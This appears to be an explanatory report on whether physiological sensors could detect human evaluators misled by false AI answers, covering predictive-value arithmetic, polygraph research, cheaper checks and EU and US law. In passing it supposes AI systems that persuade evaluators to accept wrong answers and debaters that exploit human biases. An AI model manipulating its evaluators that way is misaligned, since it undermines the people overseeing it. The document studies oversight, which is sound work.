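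This use does not require the sensor to detect belief or falsehood, so the redundancy argument does not rule it out. The sensor would still have to distinguish fatigue from other changes, such as the heart gradually slowing as people sit through a long session. It would also have to detect fatigue better than checking whether the auditor gets slower or misses errors planted among the harmless actions.

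A fatigue alarm could flag a stretch of work, but not the wrong answers within it. If an auditor made 60 checks during an hour of poor attention, someone would have to repeat all 60. The alarm would also miss false answers that persuade people who are wide awake.

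## How accurate would a flag have to be, and how could it be tested?

Most of the answers that evaluators accept are true, so even a fairly accurate sensor would mostly flag true ones. The share of its flags that are correct is its positive predictive value (PPV). If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *b* the base rate, then

PPV = *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*))

The numerator is the share of accepted answers that are false and set off the flag. The denominator is that share plus the share of accepted answers that are true but set off the flag.

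If evaluators had accepted 1,000 answers, 50 of them false, a sensor with sensitivity and specificity of 70 per cent would flag 35 of the false answers, but also 285 of the 950 true ones. Only 35 of its 320 flags, or 11 per cent, would be right. With both figures at 90 per cent, 45 of 140 flags, or 32 per cent, would be right.

In the climate-claim experiment, the best skin conductance program that Nguyen and colleagues tested was much less accurate than either. It found 44 per cent of false acceptances and wrongly flagged about 28 per cent of the other trials.

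| Sensor | False answers flagged, out of 50 | True answers flagged, out of 950 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates from the climate-claim task | 22 | 266 | 8% |
| 70% sensitivity and specificity | 35 | 285 | 11% |
| 90% sensitivity and specificity | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 95% sensitivity and specificity | 48 | 48 | 50% |

At the climate-claim rates, a flag would raise the chance that an accepted answer is false from 5 per cent to about 8 per cent. This estimate is uncertain because the test included only 36 false acceptances. The true sensitivity could easily lie between 30 and 60 per cent, and at 30 per cent the flags would be little better than random. The 28 per cent false-alarm rate also includes claims that students rejected, but flags on accepted answers should be judged by the rate for true claims that students believed.

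A developer could make flags more reliable by raising the cut-off, but the flags would then miss more errors. Honts and colleagues found a difference of 1.92 standard deviations between liars and truthful people on the polygraph. If false and true answers differed that much in their effect on evaluators, about half of the flags would be correct at a cut-off that caught half of the false answers. The rates in the climate-claim task correspond to a difference of only about 0.4 standard deviations.

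How often a flag is right depends on the base rate, the share of accepted claims that are false, as well as on the sensor. The 70 per cent sensor would be right in 70 per cent of its flags if half of the accepted claims in an experiment were false, but in only 44 per cent if a quarter were. A quarter might be false when evaluators accept nearly everything from a model that is often wrong. A sensor that does well in the laboratory could therefore do badly on a reliable AI system, even with the same accuracy, because fewer of the accepted claims would be false.

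### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council used the same arithmetic to argue against screening government employees with polygraphs. It considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than it thought polygraph screening could achieve.

| Cut-off | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
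|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Set to avoid false accusations | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first cut-off, about 200 loyal employees fail the test for every spy who does. The second cut-off classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. The National Research Council also calculated the same test's results for 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. In that group, between 83 and 98 per cent of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the cut-off.

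False acceptances are presumably far more common than spies, so the figures for evaluators are less extreme. But the Council also worried about a widespread belief it found among security officials that an employee who passes the polygraph is "cleared" of suspicion, and that worry applies to evaluators too. At the climate-claim rates, about 28 of the 711 unflagged answers (3.9 per cent) would be false, compared with 5 per cent of all answers. A developer who stopped checking unflagged answers would miss most of the errors.

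### When a weak flag is worth having

Doctors often begin with a cheap test that produces many false alarms and follow it with a more accurate one, as when a biopsy follows a mammogram. The Council pointed out that the polygraph has no such second test, and advised that a failed polygraph should lead only to further investigation. An AI answer is easier to follow up than a suspected spy, because someone can often look up a date or run code.

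A weak flag can help a developer choose which answers to recheck. A developer with time to recheck 289 of the 1,000 accepted answers would find about 14 false ones by choosing at random, and about 22 by using flags as accurate as those in the climate-claim task.

Whether rechecking flagged answers is worthwhile depends on the costs. Suppose a recheck costs £10 and always catches an error if there is one, and each false answer that slips through costs £150. Rechecking a random answer would prevent £7.50 of damage on average (5 per cent of £150), which is less than the recheck costs. Rechecking a flagged answer would prevent about £11.50. The developer would spend about £2,890 on 289 rechecks, avoid £3,330 of damage, and be about £450 better off. That is 45p per accepted answer, which would have to cover the sensors and the time evaluators spend putting them on.

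The flag would be useful only if a missed error cost between about £130 and £260. Below that range, even flagged answers would not be worth rechecking. Above it, unflagged answers would be worth rechecking too, so the developer could recheck everything and do without the sensor. For the 70 per cent sensor, the range is wider, from about £90 to £450.

The person rechecking the answers also has to catch enough of the errors. If they caught only half, the developer in this example would lose about £1,200. Missed errors are a danger with persuasive answers, as Recchia and colleagues' experiment showed.

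The discussion so far treats a flag as a reason to recheck an answer. A manager who treated it as evidence against the evaluator would usually be unfair, because with the 70 per cent sensor, about nine flags in ten would fall on answers the evaluator had judged correctly.

### People without readings

These calculations assume that the sensor gives a reading for every answer, but many people's skin barely responds. *Beyond classical metrics*, a 2026 paper on the reliability of bodily measures, states that roughly 20 per cent of healthy adults rarely or never show a response above the usual minimum size.

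The fear experiments reviewed by Lonsdorf and colleagues in *Navigating the garden of forking paths for data exclusions in fear conditioning* excluded fewer people for this reason, at most 14 per cent. But only about a third of the publications defined and excluded non-responders, and some of those counted people as non-responders only if they failed to respond to the unpleasant event itself. Someone whose skin responds to an electric shock may not respond to reading a wrong date, so non-response would probably be more common among evaluators.

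Poor recordings add to the loss. *Fear in the Theater of the Mind*, a study of fear learning with imagined pictures, excluded 12 of the 45 participants in its first experiment. Six showed no response to mild electrical stimulation, and movement or technical faults spoiled the recordings of the other six. *Computational modeling of threat learning reveals links with anxiety and neuroanatomy* excluded the skin data of 136 people, under rules that included dropping anyone missing more than half of their trials. They were older on average than the people kept in, so a skin sensor might work less well for older evaluators.

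These losses occurred in laboratories, with people sitting still for a short time, so they are a poor guide to how much data a wristband would lose over a working day of typing and reaching for coffee. The climate-claim experiment did use a wearable, on the arm. Nguyen and Jiang excluded trials with too much interference and filled in gaps in the signal, but do not report how many of each. They seem to have lost very little data in the test itself, which had 143 skin conductance trials out of the 144 expected from six students. However, the sessions lasted no more than 45 minutes.

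Researchers who exclude people without readings overstate how useful a sensor would be to an employer, who cannot exclude those staff. If a sensor detects 70 per cent of false acceptances among the 80 per cent of staff who give readings, and none among the other 20 per cent, its sensitivity across the whole workforce is 56 per cent.

### Designing a fair test

To test whether a sensor can detect false acceptance, researchers first need AI answers whose truth they have established independently. They could write a true and a false version of each answer that differ only in a detail or two. Each evaluator would see one version, chosen at random. Because some evaluators would see the true answer to a question and others the false one, a program could not do well merely by recognising the question.

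Each version should also come in a plain and a persuasive form. The persuasive form might make the same claims more confidently and give more reasons for them. If every persuasive answer in the experiment were false, a program could learn to detect the body's response to confident writing and appear to detect falsehood. A useful sensor should not raise a flag when an evaluator accepts a persuasive answer that is true.

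The evaluators should know that some answers are wrong, as they would at work, but not which ones or how many. Paying them for correct verdicts and making a rejection as quick as an approval would help ensure that they approve only answers they believe. They should also state their confidence. A comparison group should wear disconnected sensors, because of the bogus pipeline effect.

People's bodies differ, so the researchers also need a baseline for each evaluator. Nguyen and Jiang standardised the signals to reduce differences between students. A live system could calculate an evaluator's baseline only from readings taken before she reached an answer, so the experiment should follow the same rule. It might begin with ten minutes of ordinary reading and update the baseline as she works, since skin conductance and heart rate drift over a session.

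The researchers would then train a program on one group of evaluators and test it on a second group judging different questions. With 200 questions, the first group could judge 100 for training and the second group could judge the other 100 for the test.

Before looking at the test data, the researchers should publish the signals they will use, the period they will analyse, the cut-off for a flag and how they will handle missing readings. Otherwise they could try many combinations and report the best. The National Research Council saw a similar problem in computer programs for scoring polygraph charts. It found no solid evidence that the programs worked on independent data, and expected them to perform markedly worse on new people than claimed.

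The test also needs many cases in which an evaluator accepts a false answer. If a sensor's true sensitivity is 70 per cent, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 independent cases. Cases from the same person tend to be alike, so the researchers would need more if each evaluator supplied several. With ten cases per evaluator and a correlation of 0.1 between them, they would need about 610 cases from just over 60 evaluators. Evaluators who believe half of the false answers they see would have to read 20 false answers to accept ten. If a fifth of all answers were false, each evaluator would have to read 100 answers, in the test group alone.

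One false answer in five is probably more than evaluators would see at work, and people who keep finding errors may become more suspicious. The researchers could recalculate the predictive value for a lower base rate, but the sensitivity and specificity might also change when errors are rare. A second, larger experiment with 5 per cent false answers would show whether this happens.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to score the results. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accepted answers are false. A sensor with 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity would find 45 of them, yet its overall accuracy would be 90 per cent, lower than the 95 per cent achieved by labelling every answer true. The researchers should report this baseline, then compare the sensor's flags with the same number of answers picked at random.

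### Cheaper ways to find misled evaluators

Random checks are a weak baseline. A sensor should also have to outperform the several other ways a developer can look for misled evaluators without sensors.

**Seeded errors.** A developer can slip answers it knows to be false into an evaluator's normal work and count how many she accepts. The count can show whose approvals need rechecking, though not which of them are wrong. Suppose ten evaluators have each accepted 100 answers. Two of them tend to miss errors and have each accepted 15 false answers, while the other eight have accepted 20 between them. If seeded errors identify those two evaluators, rechecking their 200 approvals will uncover 30 of the 50 false answers. Of the rechecked answers, 15 per cent will be false, compared with 11 per cent of those flagged by the 70 per cent sensor. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than those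 of an AI system that has learned to be convincing.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI assistants, compared participants' confidence with whether their answers were correct. The group that received feedback on their own thinking averaged 0.75 on an index of how well confidence separated right from wrong answers, where guessing would score 0.5. The other groups did not differ significantly.

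An index of 0.75 corresponds to about 68 per cent sensitivity and specificity, assuming bell curves of equal width. If evaluators' confidence in their verdicts on AI answers were equally informative, asking them how sure they are would produce flags about as good as the 70 per cent sensor's.

That may be too hopeful, since the participants were rating their own answers rather than an AI system's. The index also only works for people who gave at least one right and one wrong answer. Judging by the published statistics, only 401 of the 704 participants qualified. Developers would have the same difficulty scoring the confidence of an evaluator who rarely makes mistakes.

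A computer can easily record how long an evaluator spends on each answer, which is enough to identify approvals made too quickly for a proper check. Slow approvals are harder to interpret, because the evaluator may have been doubtful, thorough or distracted. Any test of a sensor should also measure reading time, to rule out that the sensor is only detecting differences in reading time, as the climate-claim programs may have done.

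If a second evaluator rejects an answer that the first accepted, someone should check it again. Suppose the second evaluator rejects half of the false answers that the first accepted, and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the true ones. Then 25 of 120 disagreements, or 21 per cent, would involve a false answer. But an answer that fools one person is likely to fool another. If the second evaluator rejected only a fifth of the false answers, the figure would fall to about 10 per cent.

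The second evaluator should not see the first verdict. The National Research Council argues that letting polygraph examiners see one another's conclusions would make them agree more often but probably make the final decision less accurate.

**Delayed re-judgement.** An evaluator could judge an answer again a few days later, without a reminder of her first verdict. If she changes her mind, one of the two verdicts is wrong. This could catch mistakes due to tiredness or haste, but not a settled false belief, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Repetition may even hide errors, because it makes a claim seem truer (the illusory truth effect).

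Improving evaluators' working conditions might prevent some of their mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI as detecting signs of trouble, and lists badly designed interfaces, too little time and gaps in training among the reasons people miss them. If evaluators miss errors because the relevant source is three clicks away, a direct link to it would help more than physiological monitoring.

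### Discernment and self-knowledge

An evaluator who approves many false answers may be bad at telling true from false, or may simply approve almost everything. Signal detection theory, a way of analysing decisions made under uncertainty, separates the two. Its measure of discernment is *d*′ ("d-prime"):

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of true answers she accepts, and *F* is the share of false ones she accepts. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is about 1.28.

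Suppose a lenient evaluator accepts 90 per cent of true answers and 50 per cent of false ones, while a strict evaluator accepts 50 per cent of true answers and 10 per cent of false ones. Both have a *d*′ of 1.28, so they are equally good at telling true answers from false ones, but the lenient evaluator accepts five times as many false answers. Telling her to be stricter would make her accept fewer false answers and also reject more true ones. If an AI system's persuasive style lowered her *d*′, however, stricter instructions would not restore it.

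A second measure, meta-*d*′, describes how well a person's confidence tracks her accuracy. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain it as the *d*′ that would produce the observed confidence ratings if the person made perfect use of the evidence when rating her confidence. If an evaluator's *d*′ is 1.28 and her meta-*d*′ is 0.90, the ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′ is about 0.7, so about 30 per cent of the evidence behind her verdicts is lost when she rates her confidence.

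Confidence can track accuracy without being high. An evaluator who is 55 per cent sure when she is wrong and 65 per cent sure when she is right gives ratings that are more useful for finding errors than those of a colleague who is always 95 per cent sure. But confidence cannot reveal the errors of someone who is unable to tell true from false at all, because she gets some answers right by luck and has no way of knowing which.

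One proposal is to use both measures on the judges of AI debates, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Before choosing a winner, the judge would rate the truth of each smaller claim and her confidence in each rating. Researchers could then see whether a persuasive debater had made her worse at recognising false claims, more confident in her mistakes, or both. Another AI system would also warn of claims likely to exploit human biases, though it is unclear whether it could reliably recognise them in free-flowing argument.

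A single debate would contain too few claims to measure reliably how well a judge's confidence distinguishes right judgements from wrong ones. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested meta-*d*′ and 16 other measures by making some confidence ratings less informative. He lowered confidence by one point when people were right and raised it by one point when they were wrong. Altering 2 per cent of judgements in this way reduced the scores by an average of 1.04 standard deviations of their normal variation when he calculated each score from 400 judgements, but by only 0.35 when he used 50. A judge who rates ten claims per debate would need 40 debates to supply 400 judgements.

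The measures have other weaknesses. Rahnev found that most gave inconsistent results when the same people were retested, so a judge who seems to know her own limits in one test may not seem to in the next. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, analysed data from 6,912 people and found that all the popular measures were affected by how well people did at the task. A judge given easy debates might appear to have better self-knowledge than one given hard debates. The data sets Rahnev used also came from simple two-choice tasks, whereas the claims in a debate often depend on one another.

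Researchers could score a sensor much as they score confidence ratings, by measuring how well its readings separate an evaluator's right verdicts from her wrong ones. This would put the two on the same scale, but it would not show whether the sensor's readings contain information that her confidence ratings don't.

### Incremental validity

A new measure's incremental validity is what it adds to the information already available. To estimate it, researchers would first predict which accepted answers are false from confidence, response time, seeded errors and any other easily collected information. They would then add the sensor data and see whether the predictions improve for new people and new questions. Halko and colleagues made a similar comparison between two models, one with bodily signals and one without.

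A sensor can detect errors by itself and still add little to confidence ratings. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accepted answers are false, and a developer can recheck only 200. Rechecking the answers with the lowest confidence ratings would find 30 of the false ones. Choosing by the sensor would find 25, and choosing by the best combination of the two would find 31. The sensor alone is much better than random checks, which would find ten on average, but adding it to the confidence ratings finds only one more false answer.

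The sensor would be more useful if it made different mistakes from the cheaper methods. A developer might first use a confidence rating with 70 per cent sensitivity and specificity to select 320 of the 1,000 answers, 35 of them false. If a sensor with the same accuracy made its mistakes independently of the rating, it would flag about 110 of the 320, and about 22 per cent of those would be false, twice the share from the confidence rating alone. But the two steps together would catch only about half of the 50 false answers. And if the sensor only responded to doubts the evaluator had already reported, the second step would not raise the share.

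The National Research Council found no study that had directly measured how much the polygraph improves security screening beyond what other methods achieve. Officials in several agencies told the Council that the polygraph uncovered far more than background checks did. The Council could not tell whether this was because the test was accurate or because people confessed when they believed it worked.

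## Is it lawful to monitor evaluators' bodies at work?

Even if a sensor worked, it might be unlawful for an employer to use it. In the European Union, this depends mainly on whether believing or doubting a claim counts as an emotion, and in the United States, mainly on whether the employer uses the sensor to judge honesty.

### The EU ban

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. The only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons, so an employer cannot avoid the ban by getting an evaluator's consent.

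The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban. The first is that the science is doubtful, because emotional expression varies so much between cultures, between situations and even from moment to moment in one person. The second is that workers are in a weak position to refuse.

Elsewhere, the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) use this definition to interpret the ban. On this reading, a program may lawfully infer frustration from the wording of an evaluator's comments, but not from her typing rhythm. The guidelines count eye tracking, heartbeats and EEG as biometric data. Skin conductance presumably counts too, because the Act's definition includes data about physiological characteristics.

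Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer could not avoid the ban by hiring freelancers, because "workplace" includes remote work, contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Is belief an emotion?

The Act's preamble lists happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, disgust, embarrassment, excitement, shame, contempt, satisfaction and amusement as examples of emotions. Believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia does not obviously belong with these. The list is not exhaustive, but it contains only feelings, and people believe most facts without feeling much about them. An employer could therefore argue that a program that sorts answers into "believed" and "not believed" does not infer an emotion.

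However, the European Commission interprets "emotion" broadly, and some of its examples are about thinking as much as feeling.

| What the AI system does | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Tracks students' gaze during an online exam to catch cheating | No |
| Also detects emotional arousal or anxiety in those students | Yes |
| Infers students' interest and attention | Yes |
| Measures employees' boredom | Yes, unless poor concentration poses a specific danger |
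| Detects a pilot's fatigue to prevent accidents | No |
| Counts how often a newsreader smiles | No |

If interest and attention count as emotions, doubt probably does too. The employer might reply that the program reports only the chance that an answer is wrong, not what the evaluator feels. But a skin conductance sensor would have to estimate that chance by measuring her arousal, and the guidelines warn employers not to evade the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. The case for applying the ban is weaker for calm belief than for doubt, but an employer could hardly build a sensor that detected one without the other.

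Lying involves an intention to mislead, so the ban may not cover detecting it. Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* argues that it therefore seems to leave out intentions. The European Commission's guidelines include them, as the law firm Freshfields notes, and the Dutch data protection authority agrees. The dispute matters more for a sensor meant to catch evaluators like Tom, who approved a proof he doubted, than for one meant to catch sincere mistakes like Marta's.

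### Fatigue and safety

A fatigue alarm is easier to defend, because the Act's preamble says that physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions. But the preamble's example is a system that prevents accidents by pilots or drivers, and an auditor reading computer logs may be bored rather than tired. The employer would need a sensor that could distinguish boredom from fatigue. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the outward signs of fatigue and emotion can look alike.

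A developer might also claim the safety exception by arguing that evaluators help make AI safe. The European Commission limits this exception to protecting life and health, and excludes protecting property against theft or fraud. The developer would therefore have a better case for monitoring evaluators who check an AI system's advice on drug doses than those who check its tax advice.

Even then, the employer would have to consider whether something less intrusive would achieve the same purpose. Confidence ratings, planted errors and second opinions are less intrusive, and there is no good evidence that a sensor would work better. The medical exception is unlikely to help the employer, because the guidelines limit therapeutic uses to certified medical devices and do not allow general stress monitoring or burnout detection.

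The guidelines allow emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, if the results do not reach human resources staff or affect her assessment or promotion. A sensor that warned only the evaluator might qualify. It would be harder to defend if her supervisor could see which approvals had triggered the warning.

Emotion recognition systems that escape the ban still count as "high-risk" under the Act, which brings further requirements, including human oversight.

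### Data protection and consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to an evaluator's sensor data whether or not the AI Act bans the system. The GDPR gives extra protection to health data and to biometric data used to uniquely identify a person. Employers may use such data only under exceptions such as explicit consent.

A recording of someone's pulse can be biometric data under the AI Act without being specially protected biometric data under the GDPR, because an employer can use it to estimate doubt without identifying anyone. The recording may still be health data if it reveals something like an irregular heartbeat.

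The difference between the definitions could also weaken the AI Act's ban. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that, under the Act's preamble, "biometric data" should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If the Court of Justice limited the term to data that can identify a person, many emotion sensors would fall outside the ban. The European Commission prefers the broader definition.

Consent is a weak basis for monitoring employees because the GDPR requires people to give it freely, and an evaluator who expects to lose shifts if she refuses cannot do so. To make her consent credible, an employer would at least have to offer her the same work and pay without the sensor. The European Commission says that employers who rely on the medical or safety exception also need consent under data protection law, and must consult workers or their representatives. This is hard to reconcile with its view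 that workers are too vulnerable for emotion recognition to be acceptable in most cases.

Some employers may instead argue that their business interests outweigh the intrusion. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Hungarian data protection authority fined Budapest Bank in 2022 over its use of AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees, and ordered it to stop. The authority said that the bank should have weighed employees' interests separately because employees were its subordinates. It reached this decision without classifying the voice data as specially protected biometric data, so an employer would gain little by proving that skin conductance is ordinary personal data.

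Evaluators who get their work through online platforms may soon have more protection. From December 2026, an EU directive on platform work will forbid platforms to process data on a worker's "emotional or psychological state". Belief and doubt fit more easily under "psychological state" than under "emotion".

### Lie detectors in American workplaces

The United States has restricted lie detectors at work since 1988, when Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act (EPPA) amid doubts about their accuracy. Most private employers may not require, request or suggest that an employee or job applicant take a lie detector test. They may not use the results of such a test or punish someone for refusing to take one. The maximum civil penalty has been $26,262 since January 2025, according to the Department of Labor, and employees can also sue.

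Employees cannot sign these rights away in a contract. The statute, as published by the US Government Publishing Office, allows a waiver only as part of a written settlement of a pending complaint or lawsuit.

The legal definition of a lie detector covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers, "psychological stress evaluators" and similar devices when someone uses them to give a diagnostic opinion about a person's honesty. A polygraph must record cardiovascular activity, breathing and skin conductance together. The arm sensor in the climate-claim experiment did not record breathing, so it would not be a polygraph, but it would still count as a lie detector, as a "similar device", if an employer used it to judge honesty.

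That would leave the employer worse off, because the exemptions for private employers cover only polygraphs:

- An employer investigating a specific loss, such as theft or sabotage, may request a test from an employee who had access to the property and whom it reasonably suspects.
- Certain security firms may test job applicants.
- Companies that make or distribute controlled drugs may test some applicants and employees.

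None of these exemptions covers routine checks on the quality of someone's work. Federal, state and local governments are exempt from the Act altogether, and the federal government may test some contractors' staff in defence and intelligence work. A government laboratory could therefore test its own evaluators without breaking this law.

### Persuasion or honesty?

The EPPA would probably not cover a sensor that only estimated whether a wrong answer had persuaded an evaluator, because flagging Marta would suggest that she was mistaken, not dishonest.

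The distinction is harder to maintain when the sensor measures doubt. If an evaluator says she is 95 per cent sure and the sensor suggests she is less sure, her employer may conclude that she was not candid. The most useful sensors, those that detect unreported doubts, are therefore also the most like lie detectors. An employer could argue that it was looking for doubts she had not noticed, but the signal would not show whether she had noticed them.

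A lawful sensor could also become unlawful if its purpose changed. The definition of a lie detector covers devices whose *results* someone uses to judge honesty, so a persuasion sensor could become a lie detector if a manager used its old readings to decide whether Tom had lied about a proof.

Under federal regulations in the eCFR, their official online collection, any system that uses voice stress analysis counts as a lie detector, even if nobody gives an opinion about honesty. An employer who measured evaluators' doubts from stress in their voices therefore could not defend the practice by arguing that its purpose was not to judge honesty.

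The regulations also forbid employers to pretend to use a polygraph, for example by connecting an employee to one without intending to test her, or by merely suggesting that they might use one in an interview. An employer therefore could not use the bogus pipeline to make Tom admit his doubts. A company that ran a sensor trial on its own staff would have to be careful about giving a comparison group disconnected sensors, and should not present the equipment as a lie detector.

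As head of the Department of Labor division that enforces the EPPA, Looman (2024) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems in the Workplace* that the law covers AI systems that use eye measurements, voice analysis or facial movements to detect lies. This guidance did not discuss systems that detect persuasion. The department has since withdrawn it because President Trump revoked the executive order that had prompted it, according to the department's *Field Assistance Bulletins*. The withdrawal did not change the statute, whose definition of a lie detector was already broad enough to include AI systems that detect lies.

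### Sensors as medical examinations

An employer could still break US disability law by using a persuasion sensor that falls outside the EPPA. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) limits medical examinations of employees, whether or not they have a disability. An employer generally has to show that an examination is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces the ADA at work, warned in its fact sheet *Using Wearable Technologies Under Federal Employment Discrimination Laws* (2024) that eye trackers and EEG may count as medical examinations. Employers must keep any medical data confidential and separate from other staff records. The EEOC added that an employer could break discrimination law by punishing people based on readings from a sensor that is less accurate on dark skin, a known weakness of optical pulse sensors.

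The EEOC has since removed the fact sheet from its website, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. Another firm, Cooley, stresses in *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) that the underlying laws still apply. The National Law Review describes the removed documents as non-binding, so employers are still subject to the same rules but no longer have the EEOC's explanation of them. It is still uncertain whether a court would treat a skin conductance reading as a medical examination if the employer used it only to choose which answers to recheck.

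### Volunteers in research

Researchers have much more freedom than employers. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The European Commission gives the example of research into how people respond to deceptive AI, which is close to a study of evaluators who believe false answers. Researchers must still follow data protection law and recognised ethical standards. The GDPR has separate provisions for research using health data. A volunteer who can leave without losing her job can also consent more freely than an employee.

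The Act also exempts research and testing on a system before it is sold or put into service, but this exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. In the European Commission's example, a city testing facial recognition on volunteers at a street carnival must follow the Act's rules. A developer that tested a sensor on evaluators during their normal shifts could also have to follow them, even if it called the trial research. If a laboratory study produced a working sensor, the ban could still apply once an employer started using it.

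The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act (EPPA) has no exemption for research, but it regulates how employers treat employees and job applicants. A university that tests volunteers who do not work for it, with ethics approval and informed consent, is not acting as their employer. A company that invites its own evaluators to join a lie-detection study is acting as their employer. Making the study voluntary would not solve the problem, because the law forbids employers even to suggest such a test. It would be safer for an independent university to recruit people from outside the company and keep their individual readings from any employer.
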